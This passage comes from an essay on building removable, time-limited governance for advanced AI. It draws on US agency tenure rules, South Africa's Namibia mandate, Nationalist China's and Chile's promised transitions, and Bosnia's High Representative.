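Fixed terms limit a president's control of an agency less if the president can dismiss its members at will. The Fed has seven governors with staggered fourteen-year terms, so one term ends every two years. If nobody leaves early, a president fills two seats in four years and would need most of a second term to appoint a majority. Without removal protection, the same president could dismiss all seven at once. The Senate would still have to confirm permanent replacements, and the attention a dismissal attracts may be enough to deter a president when the commission is popular.

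Investigators could work for Congress instead. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves a fifteen-year term and can be removed only by Congress. The office cannot enforce the law, however, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that officials whom Congress can remove may not do so. An AI audit office on this model could tell the public that a laboratory's safeguards had failed, but it would depend on others to act.

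Judges have the most secure tenure and can give binding orders, but they have to wait for a case and know little about training runs. State regulators avoid the problem in *Slaughter* because it concerns only the federal president, and California and Delaware have already won commitments from OpenAI, but Congress can override state law. Calling a federal regulator private would not help, since the auditors' board in *Free Enterprise Fund* was legally a nonprofit corporation and the Supreme Court still struck down its removal protection. A private arrangement, such as a trust that can remove a company's directors, is out of the president's reach but has no authority over other companies. International inspectors cannot be fired by the president either, but the president can refuse them entry.

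If Congress still wanted a commission that could give orders, the Congressional Research Service suggests using procedural rules. The Supreme Court has not so far questioned such rules. Congress could require a quorum, or enough votes that at least one member of the minority party must agree. The effect depends on how the law sets the voting threshold. Suppose the president fires the two minority-party members of a five-member commission. If the law requires four votes to act, the remaining three can do nothing. If it requires four-fifths of the members in office, the three can act when they all agree.

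Whether paralysis is a good result depends on what companies may do in the meantime. If a laboratory can release any model that the commission has not forbidden, a president can deregulate the whole industry by emptying the commission's seats. If every release needs a licence, empty seats stop all new releases, and companies will press the president to fill them. To require licences, Congress would have to accept the risk that a dispute over appointments blocks useful models for months.

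Gorsuch also pointed out that Congress can give power away more easily than it can take it back. If everybody voted, a bill to create the commission would need 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate, though Senate rules often raise the latter to 60. If the president vetoed a later bill to reclaim the power, Congress would need 290 and 67 votes to override the veto. If the commission's powers instead expired after six years unless Congress renewed them, a president who wanted to keep them would need Congress to vote for renewal. The ban on releasing unlicensed models should not lapse with them, and neither should the OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release.

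## South Africa's mandate over Namibia

In October 1966 the United Nations General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia, but South Africa stayed until March 1990. This is the clearest case of an international trustee dismissed against its will. The American commissioners whom Donald Trump dismissed, by contrast, lost their offices at once and had to sue to get them back.

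### A trust without an exit clause

South African troops had taken the territory from Germany in 1915, and South Africa's leaders hoped to annex it. US President Woodrow Wilson wanted the new League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, to run Germany's former colonies itself. The compromise was a system of mandates, under which a state would govern each territory on the League's behalf because the well-being and development of its people formed "a sacred trust of civilisation".

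The League confirmed South Africa's mandate in December 1920. Under the terms described in the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971), South Africa had to promote the inhabitants' well-being and send the League's Council a full report every year for a commission of experts to examine. In return, it could govern the territory under its own laws, almost as if it were a South African province.

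The text deliberately gave no date for the end of the trust and no way to replace the trustee. Jan Smuts, later South Africa's prime minister, had proposed in 1918 that the League should be able to take a mandate away after "flagrant and prolonged abuse", though he was writing about other territories. Wilson's draft would have let the inhabitants ask the League for a different trustee. The British judge Fitzmaurice (1971) recounts in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice* that the governments expecting to receive mandates objected, and the idea was dropped. Arthur Balfour, representing Britain, argued that the system could work only if the trustees had security of tenure. France's representative added that nobody would invest much in a territory they might lose.

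The League's voting rules protected the trustee too. Council decisions had to be unanimous, and a state could attend and vote when the Council discussed its mandate, so a decision to remove South Africa would apparently have needed South Africa's agreement. The inhabitants could petition the League, but they had to send their complaints through the South African government.

In 1922 South African forces used aircraft against the Bondelswarts, a Nama community that had resisted a tax on dogs, and killed about a hundred people. The League's experts criticised the administration, but South Africa kept the mandate.

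### The supervisor disappears

The League dissolved itself in April 1946. The new United Nations had its own trusteeship system, with stronger supervision. Every other country with a mandate either moved its territories into that system or gave them independence. South Africa asked the General Assembly to let it absorb South West Africa. When the Assembly refused, South Africa kept the territory outside the trusteeship system, and in July 1949 it announced that it would send no more reports, "in the interests of efficient administration".

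South Africa argued that the mandate had ended with the League and that, even if it had not, the duty to report had ended because the League no longer existed to receive reports. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, rejected both arguments in *International Status of South West Africa* (1950). The judges held unanimously that the territory was still under the mandate, and by twelve votes to two that South Africa's obligations continued, with the UN now supervising.

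The reasoning is hard to fault. South Africa's only right to govern came from the mandate, so if the mandate had lapsed, South Africa's authority had too, and it could not keep the powers without the duties. South Africa later claimed other rights to the territory, including one based on military conquest, and told the Court in 1971 that no law prevented annexation.

A trust over AI could face the same argument if its regulator or auditor closed down. The founders could settle it in advance by providing that the trustee's powers lapse unless a new supervisor takes over within a few months.

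The 1950 opinion was advisory, so South Africa was free to ignore it. Talks continued until 1959. During them the UN offered supervision no stricter than the League's, and South Africa refused that too.

### Who could sue for the inhabitants?

Only states can bring cases before the International Court, so the people of South West Africa could not. In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, the two black African states that had belonged to the League, sued South Africa in their place. Unlike an advisory opinion, a judgment in their case would be binding. The two states relied on a clause under which "any dispute whatever" about the mandate between South Africa and another League member went to the League's court. The International Court had since taken over that court's role.

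South Africa replied that the Court had no power to hear the case. The American lawyer Bishop records that the judges rejected this objection in 1962 by eight votes to seven. The hearings on the substance lasted from March to November 1965. Observers expected a ruling on apartheid, the system of racial separation that South Africa had extended to the territory. Instead, on 18 July 1966, the Court decided that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal interest in the case. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Percy Spender of Australia, broke the tie with a second vote.

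According to the majority in the International Court of Justice's *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966), a mandate contained two kinds of promise. Some protected the interests of individual League members, such as the right of their missionaries to work in the territory. Others concerned the treatment of the inhabitants, and South Africa owed those to the League as a body. Liberia could therefore sue if South Africa expelled a Liberian missionary, but not if it oppressed the whole population.

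The League no longer existed, so perhaps nobody could enforce the second kind of promise in court. The majority accepted this possibility, but said that judges could not invent a right just because one was needed. They also refused to recognise an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest. They thought a trustee answerable separately to forty or fifty governments with different opinions would have been in an impossible position.

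That last worry is reasonable, and courts restrict suits against charities for much the same reason. But a charity's beneficiaries have an attorney general who can sue for them, and the people of South West Africa had no one who could do so. Padilla Nervo (1966), one of the seven dissenters, was convinced in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Padilla Nervo* that Ethiopia and Liberia had a legal interest in whether South Africa kept the sacred trust.

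Luck also contributed to the outcome. Of the judges who had voted to hear the case in 1962, one had died and another was too ill to sit. The Pakistani judge Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, who had joined the Court since then, took no part. A fiercely partisan 1966 article, reproduced by South African History Online, alleges that Spender pressed him to stand aside. Spender (1966) also argued in a declaration that judges should not use separate opinions to discuss questions the judgment had left undecided. This would have kept the dissenters from writing about apartheid, but several did so anyway.

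Asian and African governments were furious. AALCO, their joint body on international law, complained that the crucial questions about South Africa's conduct remained unanswered after so much effort and expense.

International law has since moved towards the dissenters. In 2022 the Court let The Gambia sue Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya minority, although The Gambia had not itself been injured, because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in the others obeying it. An AI trust for all humanity could adopt that rule from the start by naming, say, twenty governments and organisations, any of which could sue the trustees without proving a loss. A named list would also address the 1966 majority's worry about trustees having too many masters, since the twenty could enforce the trust but would have no say in how the trustees ran it.

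### Resolution 2145

After failing in court, South Africa's opponents returned to the General Assembly. On 27 October 1966 it voted 114 to 2, with three abstentions, that South Africa had failed in its obligations and that the mandate was over, according to the UN record of *Question of South West Africa* (1966). Only Portugal joined South Africa in voting against. The United Nations took direct responsibility for the territory.

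An earlier draft of the resolution had the UN General Assembly "take over" the mandate. In the debate, one speaker warned that if the resolution called the mandate terminated, South Africa could say that everyone now agreed with its claim that the mandate had already ended. The final text addressed this by adding that South Africa had no other right to govern Namibia.

The majority was also less solid than the vote suggested. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gros* (1971), the French judge counted 24 states that opposed the resolution or expressed doubts, including 19 that voted for it. Belgium wanted the Assembly's legal powers clarified, and Israel thought political wisdom might have to come before legal niceties. Even so, 95 of the 119 states that took part had no recorded reservations.

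The UN Security Council, which can give binding orders, told South Africa to leave Namibia by 4 October 1969, but South Africa stayed. In January 1970 the Council voted thirteen to none, with France and Britain abstaining, for resolution 276, which declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. Six months later the Council asked the International Court of Justice what that meant for other countries.

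### Revocation without a revocation clause

On 21 June 1971, the Court held by thirteen votes to two that South Africa was in Namibia illegally and had to leave immediately. By eleven to four, it held that other UN members must not do anything that recognised or supported South African rule there.

First, though, the Court had to explain how anyone could revoke a mandate whose text did not mention revocation. It reasoned from the law of treaties that if one party commits a fundamental breach, by repudiating the agreement or violating something essential to its purpose, the other may end the agreement. This right comes from general international law, so it exists whether or not the drafters wrote it down. On this view, the right applied to the 1920 mandate unless someone could show that the mandate excluded it.

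South Africa replied that the League could have acted only by unanimous vote, and so only with South Africa's consent. The Court rejected this as absurd because a wrongdoer cannot be entitled to veto its own removal. It also drew on the 1966 judgment, reasoning that if only the League, acting through its own organs, could call South Africa to account, then the UN could do the same, having taken over the League's supervisory role.

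The Court then had to find a breach, and it relied on breaches that needed little investigation. South Africa's refusal to report was well known, and its apartheid laws were public. The judges refused South Africa's request to submit more evidence about the purpose and effects of those laws. They also rejected its offer of a plebiscite supervised jointly by the Court and South Africa, reasoning that the mandate had already ended. A vote held while South Africa still controlled the police might have revealed little about what the inhabitants wanted. South Africa had consulted them in 1946, mostly through tribal leaders, and had used the result to support its request to absorb the territory.

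Fitzmaurice, who had been in the majority in 1966, was now one of the two dissenters. His best argument was that the governments of 1919 had discussed a power of removal and dropped it, so it was perverse to read the mandate as though they had adopted it. The UN's own trusteeship agreements after 1945 had no power of removal either, because no governing state would have accepted one. He compared the Court's approach to declaring that the King of Ruritania, having broken international law, was no longer king.

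Fitzmaurice was probably right about what the founders intended. He quoted assurances that some of the mandates were meant to be ownership in all but name. The Court answered that the discussions of 1919 were a general exchange of views, and that a right which comes from general law doesn't depend on the founders' intentions. That seems the better rule for a trust, because a trustee who could never be removed, however serious the breach, would in effect be an owner.

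His procedural objections were stronger. The duty to report to the UN rested on an advisory opinion, which was not binding, and no court had ever examined the evidence on apartheid's effects. Gros similarly objected that even if the mandate was a treaty, one party could not end it merely by alleging that the other had broken it. A conciliator, arbitrator or court had to decide between them first. The General Assembly had accused South Africa of breaking the mandate and found it guilty in the same resolution. The Court replied that judging the trustee's conduct is a supervisor's job.

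Someone drafting an AI trust could satisfy both sides. The document could make refusing an inspection or withholding a report a ground for removal, since outsiders can see either one without access to the laboratory, and name an arbitrator to confirm the breach within weeks. Fitzmaurice himself suggested a review after a set number of years, with the trustee taking part, which he considered the normal method for changing trustees. If the League had reviewed the mandates every ten years, South Africa would have had to defend its record in 1930 and 1940, before its quarrel with the UN.

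### Twenty-three years of staying put

The International Court of Justice acknowledged that calling a situation illegal does not end it. In 1967 the General Assembly had appointed a council to govern the territory and hoped for independence by June 1968. South Africa would not let the council in, so it worked from New York and issued travel documents to exiles.

In its 1971 opinion, the International Court of Justice told states not to make treaties with South Africa about Namibia, post consuls there or do business that would entrench South African rule. States could still recognise birth, death and marriage certificates, so that ordinary Namibians would not suffer. The court left stronger measures to the Security Council, where France, Britain and the United States vetoed sanctions over Namibia in 1975, 1976 and 1981. Britain did not accept the opinion and bought uranium from Namibia's Rössing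 mine.

Namibians also resisted South African rule themselves. SWAPO, the main independence movement, began an armed struggle in August 1966, less than six weeks after the Court rejected the claims of Ethiopia and Liberia. Days after the 1971 opinion, the leaders of the two largest black Lutheran churches wrote to South Africa's prime minister in support of it, and that December thousands of contract workers went on strike. When neighbouring Angola became independent in 1975, SWAPO gained bases across the border. South Africa attacked those bases and fought Angola's new government, which Cuba sent troops to defend.

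In September 1978 the Security Council passed resolution 435 by twelve votes to none, with two abstentions. It approved a plan for a ceasefire, the withdrawal of most South African troops and an election under UN supervision. South Africa had accepted the plan in principle, but then held an election of its own, which SWAPO boycotted. From 1981 the United States and South Africa insisted that Cuban troops leave Angola first. The plan took effect on 1 April 1989, more than ten years after the vote.

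### What made South Africa leave

The war in Angola probably mattered most. Heavy fighting around the town of Cuito Cuanavale in 1987 and 1988 ended without a clear winner, and historians still argue about it. Cuba then moved thousands of troops and modern aircraft close to the Namibian border. In June 1988 an air raid killed about a dozen young white conscripts at a dam just inside Angola. South Africa could still hold Namibia, where SWAPO had never captured any territory, but holding on was taking more money and more white lives.

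Sanctions made the war harder to pay for and to fight. A binding UN arms embargo, imposed in 1977, made it hard for South Africa to replace ageing fighter aircraft, and foreign banks refused to renew its loans in 1985. Both measures were aimed more at apartheid inside South Africa than at Namibia. They did not make the government give up power at home until later, so they can hardly have been enough by themselves to make it leave Namibia.

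The parties also reached a deal that each side could present as a success. In December 1988 South Africa agreed to carry out resolution 435, and Cuba agreed to bring its roughly 50,000 soldiers home from Angola by the middle of 1991. South Africa could tell its voters that it had got the Cubans out. The Soviet Union, which paid for much of the Angolan and Cuban war effort, wanted the war to end too.

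The resolutions and opinions had little effect on when South Africa left Namibia, but they had a considerable effect on what replaced its rule. South Africa had set up local governments there and might have declared one of them independent, as it did in 1976 with Transkei, one of its black "homelands". No other country recognised Transkei, and a Namibian government chosen by South Africa would have gone unrecognised too, because UN members had a duty not to recognise South African rule in Namibia. Namibia could gain internationally accepted independence only through the UN plan.

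About 8,000 UN staff, soldiers and police supervised the handover. SWAPO fighters crossed the border on the first day, and South African-led forces killed more than 300 of them. A South African official ran the election that November, but the UN's representative, Martti Ahtisaari, had to be satisfied at each stage and certified the result. About 97% of voters took part. SWAPO won 41 of the 72 seats, seven short of the two-thirds it needed to write the constitution alone, so it had to bargain with its opponents. All the parties approved the constitution, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

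South Africa was a middling power that relied on foreign loans and had trouble replacing its aircraft. Nearly every government agreed that it should leave Namibia, yet it stayed for more than 23 years after the UN revoked its mandate. A trustee with decisive AI might depend on outsiders for much less. Its opponents would do better to secure control over something it needs, such as its supply of chips, before a dispute begins, because the members of the Security Council could not agree to use such leverage against South Africa once the dispute over Namibia was under way.

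The handover in 1990 left out Walvis Bay, the only deep-water port on Namibia's coast, which South Africa kept until 1 March 1994. The port had never been part of the mandate, because Britain had annexed it in 1878, before Germany took the land around it. An AI trust could leave a similar gap if the trust document covered a model's weights but somebody else owned the data centre that ran them.

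## Two regimes that promised to give power back: Nationalist China and Taiwan, and Chile

The founders of the Namibia mandate deliberately left out any way to end it, but the Nationalist Party in China and the generals who ruled Chile after 1973 both wrote the end of their own rule into law. The Chilean generals lost the vote their constitution scheduled and handed over the presidency seventeen months later. The Nationalists set a deadline of 1935, but the people they governed did not directly elect a president until 1996, when the party's rule covered only Taiwan and a few smaller islands.

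### Sun Yat-sen's test for each county

Sun Yat-sen, who founded the Nationalist Party, was the first president of the republic that replaced China's last emperor in 1912. Within a few years its parliament was powerless and rival generals were fighting over the provinces. Sun concluded that China had moved to elections too fast. His 1918 plan, translated in *Selections from A Program of National Reconstruction*, divided the revolution into three stages: military government to destroy the old order, political tutelage to teach people to govern themselves, and then constitutional government.

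Sun turned the plan into a procedure in 1924, in the 25 articles of his *Programme of National Reconstruction*. The government would send trained officials to every county. A county would pass once it had completed a census and a land survey, organised an efficient police force and built roads throughout the county. Its people also had to be able to use their rights to elect and recall officials and to propose and vote on laws, and had to pledge to carry out the principles of the revolution. When every county in a province had passed, the province would move to constitutional government. When more than half the provinces had done so, a national congress would adopt a constitution and the country would hold a national election. The government would resign three months later.

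The last steps are admirably exact, but the test is less so. People can disagree about whether a police force is efficient, and the pledge meant a county could fail for its residents' political opinions. The programme named nobody to judge the results, so the job fell to the government that would have to resign if enough counties passed.

The test was also much harder to pass than it looks. China had 28 provinces and about 1,900 counties, or roughly 68 per province. If each county had a 95% chance of being ready, independently of the others, a typical province would have only a 3% chance that all its counties were ready. For half the provinces to qualify, about 99% of counties would have to pass.

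Sun had once preferred fixed time limits. His movement's 1905 manifesto allowed three years of military rule in each district and then six years under a provisional constitution. The 1924 programme had no time limit.

### The party as examiner

Sun died in 1925. Three years later his successor as the party's leading figure, the general Chiang Kai-shek, took Beijing, and the party announced that tutelage had begun. *抗戰前以黨訓政邁向制憲史實之研究* (劉, 2006), a history published in a Taiwanese military journal, describes how tutelage worked. The party's national congress exercised the powers of the future national assembly, and the party's central executive committee did so between congresses. An early draft of the 1931 provisional constitution would have created a separate committee to interpret it, but the final version gave that power to the central executive committee too. Criticism was risky, because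 an emergency law of the same year set a prison term of five to fifteen years for spreading doctrines incompatible with Sun's, if the aim was to endanger the republic.

According to *從訓政到憲政*, a Chinese-language history of the transition, the party added a deadline in June 1929, when its central committee resolved that tutelage would end in 1935, after six years, and that every county would be self-governing by the end of 1934. In 1935 a party congress admitted that county reorganisation due in 1930 was still unfinished, and explained that the party had spent all its energy on saving the country. Even by 1937, hardly any county had an elected council.

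By then the leaders had stopped waiting for the counties. In December 1932, with Japan occupying Manchuria, they agreed to call a national assembly that would adopt a constitution whether or not the test had been passed. They then missed five dates for it:

- March 1935. The party had just sent the draft constitution back for changes, which ended up strengthening the president.
- 12 November 1936, Sun's birthday. Officials had not finished organising the election of delegates.
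- 12 November 1937. Japan had begun a full-scale invasion that summer.
- 12 November 1940. The party decided that wartime travel was too difficult, and this time it set no new date.
- 12 November 1945. Japan had surrendered, but the political situation had changed, and the party put the assembly off again.

The assembly finally opened in November 1946, boycotted by the Communists, and adopted a constitution on 25 December. *從訓政到憲政* argues that tutelage lasted twenty years instead of six because of the war with Japan. 劉, who is sympathetic to the party, adds that no system of tutelage could have worked smoothly in a country so poor and divided. These are fair explanations for most of the delay, but the deadline had passed two years before the full-scale war began. The deadline was also easy to let pass, because the people who had set it could change it at a committee meeting.

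Despite the delays, the party protected its own place in the assembly. Under the 1936 election law, voters could choose only among candidates the government had approved, and members of the party's central committee got seats automatically. A 1937 revision dropped the approval requirement but let the government appoint 240 delegates.

Tutelage did give some people practice in public debate. From 1938 a People's Political Council, whose members the government selected from several parties, could question ministers and make proposals. Its members pressed for a constitution in 1939, and the party responded by setting the 1940 date. Provinces had similar councils. In Sichuan, councillors made 1,510 proposals in five years, while the provincial government submitted 31 for them to consider. A researcher quoted in *從訓政到憲政* concludes that the government still ran the province more or less alone.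 The councillors learned to give advice but had little practice in making binding decisions.

### Forty years in the same seats

The constitution took effect on 25 December 1947. It set three-year terms for legislators and six-year terms for members of the National Assembly, which elected the president and could amend the constitution. Voters across China filled the seats that winter, in the middle of a civil war with the Communists. In April 1948 the new Assembly added the Temporary Provisions, which let the president take emergency measures without the legislature's consent. They were to last until the president declared the Communist rebellion over. The Assembly was supposed to review them by the end of 1950, but by then the Communists had won the mainland and Chiang's government had fled to Taiwan, and the review never happened. The provisions lasted 43 years. In 1960 the Assembly used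 them to exempt Chiang from the two-term limit, and he died in office in 1975. Martial law, imposed on Taiwan in 1949, continued until 1987, along with a ban on new parties.

The legislators' terms ran out in May 1951. Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 261* (1990), a ruling by Taiwan's constitutional court with a translator's note on the history, records that the president and the legislature extended the terms three times, by a year each time. In 1954 the government asked the court what to do next. The judges held that the members could stay until voters had lawfully elected successors. The government claimed to represent all of China but could not hold elections in the parts that the Communists ruled, so no successors were elected.

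The National Assembly did not need a ruling, because under the constitution its members' terms ended only when the next Assembly met. This clause kept delegates in their seats from 1948 to 1991, though it closely resembles the rule that lets some American commissioners stay until a successor takes office. Taiwan's voters could fill some additional seats from 1969, but the original members still outnumbered the new ones. The court confirmed in *J. Y. Interpretation No.150* that the Temporary Provisions had not lengthened anybody's term.

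Meanwhile Taiwan had arguably passed Sun's test. An early article on Taiwan Today, a government news site, defended giving the island local self-government without tutelage because it already met Sun's conditions, such as the census and the land survey. Taiwan's counties began electing their own leaders around 1950. But Sun's programme required more than half of China's provinces to pass, and the government now controlled only one province and some islands of another. Read literally, the condition could no longer be met.

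### Why the Nationalists gave way

In 1986 opponents founded the Democratic Progressive Party in defiance of the ban. President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, chose not to arrest them and ended martial law the next year. He died in 1988, and his vice-president, Lee Teng-hui, succeeded him. In March 1990 thousands of students occupied the square around Chiang Kai-shek's memorial in Taipei, angry that the ageing Assembly was about to choose the president again. The Assembly elected Lee on 21 March, the last time it chose a president, according to the Taiwan Politics Database. Lee met the students and promised them reform.

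The legislature had run into the question of its old members' terms while reviewing the budget, and in April it asked the court to rule. On 21 June the judges held that democracy required periodic elections, and that the 1954 ruling was never intended to let anyone stay indefinitely. Members who had never faced re-election had to stop work by 31 December 1991, a date set by the judges and not by any law. Those who were too ill to work, or who rarely attended, had to leave at once.

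Only the Assembly could amend the constitution, so the old delegates had to approve part of the process that would replace them. According to Taiwan Today, the government split the revision into two stages because the public would have strongly opposed letting delegates from the 1940s rewrite the constitution. In April 1991 they abolished the Temporary Provisions and authorised the election of a new Assembly, which would make the main revisions. The old delegates left by the end of the year, many with large retirement payments. Voters elected a new legislature in 1992, and on 23 March 1996 they elected Lee president with 54% of the vote.

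Sun's programme dated from 1924, so its promise cannot explain why the change came when it did. By then Taiwan had become far richer and better educated. Most of its people came from families that had lived there since before 1945, and they had little share in a parliament chosen on the mainland. The United Nations had given China's seat to the Communist government in 1971, and the United States switched recognition in 1979, so the claim to govern all of China no longer had much support abroad. *Political Development in 20th-Century Taiwan* (2001), an article in The China Quarterly, notes that under Nationalist rule citizenship gradually came to match the territory the state controlled. In effect the beneficiary had changed from the people of China to the people of Taiwan, who could vote. The party also had good reason to expect to win elections, and it kept the presidency until 2000.

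Sun's promise probably mattered more to how the party gave up power. Party members learned from his doctrine that their monopoly was a temporary stage, and the 1947 constitution already described a democracy. The opposition could therefore ask the government to obey its own constitution, and the judges could interpret that constitution to end the old parliament.

### Chile's scheduled vote

On 11 September 1973 the commanders of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police overthrew President Salvador Allende. Their regime killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people. The four commanders formed a junta that could pass laws only by unanimous vote, and the army's commander, Augusto Pinochet, became president.

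In 1980 Chile's military government put a new constitution to a referendum, with no electoral register and political parties banned, and announced that 67% had approved it. The permanent articles provided for an elected government with strong military safeguards, but 29 transitional articles would apply first. Under these, Pinochet would be president for eight years from 11 March 1981, while the junta made the laws. Before the eight years ended, the four commanders would agree on a single candidate for the next term, or the National Security Council would choose one if they could not agree. Voters would then vote yes or no on that candidate.

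If voters said yes, the candidate would serve another eight years, and an elected Congress would take office during the first. If they said no, Pinochet would stay for one extra year, with open elections for president and Congress before it ended. In the meantime, the junta could amend the constitution only with voters' approval in another plebiscite. This made the date much firmer than the Nationalists' date of 1935, because the rulers could not move it by themselves.

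### How the rules came to bind the generals

In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), Robert Barros, a political scientist who studied the junta's records, argues that a dictatorship can be bound by law. He says this happened in Chile because several commanders shared power. Pinochet controlled the army and the presidency, so the navy, the air force and the police had the most to fear from him. They wanted written rules about who could legislate, how long the president could stay and who would settle disputes. They had already seen the risk of disagreeing with him in 1978, when he and the other two commanders dismissed the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, who wanted a timetable for returning to civilian rule. Most of the air force's generals left with Leigh.

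It is hard to write rules of this kind that bind only one person. A court that could stop the president from overriding the junta also had to be able to reject a law that the president and the whole junta wanted. The constitution created such a court, the seven-member Constitutional Tribunal, which the generals intended mainly as a check on the elected governments that would follow them. But it opened in 1981, and for the next nine years, which Barros covers in the chapter "Even Custom Shoes Bind", the only laws it could review were the junta's own.

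The important ruling, on 24 September 1985, concerned the electoral court. The junta had drafted a law under which this court would start work only with the first congressional elections, after the plebiscite on Pinochet, so the regime could have run the plebiscite through a body of its own choosing. One transitional article supported the junta, because it linked the court to those elections. But a divided Tribunal held that the constitution promised a genuine public system for plebiscites too, so the court had to be ready for this one. The Supreme Court, not Pinochet, would choose most of the electoral court's members. The Tribunal later reviewed the laws on voter registration, parties and counting. By 1988 Chile had an electoral register, legal opposition parties and party agents at the polling tables, none of which it had in 1980.

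All the Tribunal's members owed their seats to the regime or to a Supreme Court that had been friendly to it. They ruled against it anyway, perhaps because they had no other way to make the regime's promised vote believable. But the rules that constrained the regime were mostly about sharing and passing on power, and the Tribunal did little for the regime's victims. Another transitional article let Pinochet detain and exile people with almost no judicial control, and in March 1985, six months before the ruling, police officers kidnapped and murdered three Communists.

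### The night of 5 October 1988

The commanders chose Pinochet as their candidate at the end of August. Both sides got fifteen minutes of free television a night, and turnout was about 97% of registered voters. In the evening the government announced small, partial results that showed Pinochet ahead, then stopped announcing results. The opposition's agents had collected results from polling tables across the country, and their independent count showed him losing. After midnight Fernando Matthei, who had replaced Leigh as air force commander, told reporters on the way into the presidential palace that the No side had won. According to Matthei's later account, Pinochet then asked the other commanders to sign a document giving him emergency powers, and they refused. The final result was 56% to 44% against him.

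The commanders had practical reasons for refusing. Emergency powers would have gone to Pinochet, who was already stronger than they were, while their own positions rested on the constitution he wanted to set aside. Too many people already knew the result for anyone to change it quietly, and keeping power would probably have meant shooting at crowds. The United States had publicly warned the regime not to interfere with the vote. The regime's civilian allies had admitted defeat on television and wanted to compete in the next elections.

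Losing was also fairly comfortable for the generals, because they would leave under a constitution they had written. Parties of the left and right immediately asked for changes to it. *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* records that the new interior minister, Carlos Cáceres, announced talks with them in late December. Voters approved the resulting amendments in July 1989. One amendment raised the number of elected senators from 26 to 38, which cut the nine appointed senators' share of seats from about 26% to 19%. The opposition's candidate, Patricio Aylwin, won the presidential election in December 1989, and Pinochet handed over the presidency on 11 March 1990.

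### What the generals kept

| Privilege | What it did | How it ended | Years after the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinochet's command of the army | Kept him in charge of the troops, and no elected president could dismiss him | His fixed term ran out in March 1998 | 8 |
| Pinochet's seat in the Senate for life | Gave him immunity unless a court removed it | He took the seat in 1998 and resigned in 2002 | 12 |
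| Commanders' protection from dismissal | Stopped presidents from replacing the heads of the armed forces | Constitutional reform in 2005 | 15 |
| Nine appointed senators | Gave the right a majority that it had not won | The same reform, effective in March 2006 | 16 |
| Two-seat electoral districts | Let the second-largest list win half the seats with little more than a third of the vote | Congress replaced them in 2015 | 25 |
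| A tenth of the state copper company's exports for weapons | Gave the armed forces money that Congress did not vote on | Congress repealed it in 2019 | 29 |

Aylwin's coalition won a comfortable majority of the elected seats, 22 of 38, but the appointed senators immediately reduced it to a minority, with 22 of 47. Pinochet also used his command to put troops on alert in 1990 and 1993, while officials were looking into payments that the army had made to his son. The civilian government treated the investigations more cautiously afterwards.

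Pinochet's command of the army had an end date, and he left on time. Ending the privileges that had no end date required a vote in Congress, where the people who benefited from them could block it. Congress abolished the appointed Senate seats only after elected presidents had begun to fill some of them, when the right no longer gained much by defending them. The constitution remained in force after voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023.

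The Nationalists on Taiwan needed fewer legal guarantees because they kept winning elections. They also held on to the party's businesses and buildings, some of which the party had acquired from the state under one-party rule. Taiwan passed a law to investigate and recover such assets only in 2016, twenty years after its first direct presidential election.

### A condition and a date

Under Sun's programme, the party judged whether the people were ready for democracy and stayed in power as long as it decided they were not, whereas in Chile the voters judged the ruler. The Chilean test was also much easier to check. Thousands of volunteers can count ballots and compare their totals with the government's, but nobody can prove that a county is ready for democracy.

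A trust over AI that ends "when humanity is ready" would repeat Sun's mistake, particularly if the trustee wrote the test for readiness. Having outsiders write the test, as foreign governments did in Bosnia, removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves "ready" vague. A vote of the beneficiaries on a fixed date would be clearer, but nobody has ever held a worldwide vote, and a smaller group would have to vote on humanity's behalf.

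The trustee would have to be unable to change the date, as the party could with its 1935 deadline, and the body that certifies the vote should be operating well before it. The Tribunal ruled three years before the vote, when the generals expected to win and had less reason to resist. They might have reacted differently to a ruling in September 1988.

Chile's date also guaranteed only a vote, and power would be handed over if No won. If about one voter in sixteen had switched from No to Yes, Pinochet would have been entitled to rule until 1997.

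The plural body that Barros describes would be hard to copy. Each Chilean commander had his own officers, weapons and bases, so the others could not ignore him. Five trustees who share one laboratory are not plural in this sense, because whoever controls the laboratory controls everything. A closer match would be for one party to hold the model's weights, another the chips and a third the authority to run the model. Each would want rules that protected it from the others, although all three could still agree to keep the power for themselves.

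### Would they have left anyway?

A sceptic could say that the drafting hardly mattered. China in the 1930s was poor, divided and under attack, while Taiwan in the 1980s was prosperous and dependent on American goodwill. Military governments were falling across South America when Chile's generals left.

For China and Taiwan this is mostly right. The court interpreted the same constitution in 1954 and 1990 and reached opposite results, so the wording cannot explain the difference. It is hard to believe that a better-written county test would have survived the Japanese invasion, or that any clause would have made Chiang Kai-shek call a free election on Taiwan in 1955.

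Chile is a better case for drafting termination conditions. The economy shrank by more than a tenth in 1982 and mass protests began the following year, but Pinochet survived both. He lost office after the 1988 vote, which was held while the economy was growing at about 7% a year. If hardship or protest had decided the timing, he would probably have gone sooner, and growth did not keep him in office. The schedule in the constitution's transitional articles fits the timing better than protest or the state of the economy, although foreign pressure and the example of Chile's neighbours surely made it harder to cheat.

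Uruguay's generals had faced a similar vote in November 1980, when they put their own draft constitution to a referendum. They lost by 57% to 43% and accepted the result. But no rule or timetable specified what should happen after a defeat, and they did not hand over power to an elected president until March 1985.

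## The High Representative in Bosnia

The High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina is a foreign official who can impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. The office dates from the 1995 peace agreement. The governments that oversee it planned to close it in June 2007, but it was still open in December 2026. In Bosnia a separate body judges readiness using a published list of conditions, whereas Sun Yat-sen's government was to judge its own people's readiness.

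### A coordinator who became a lawmaker

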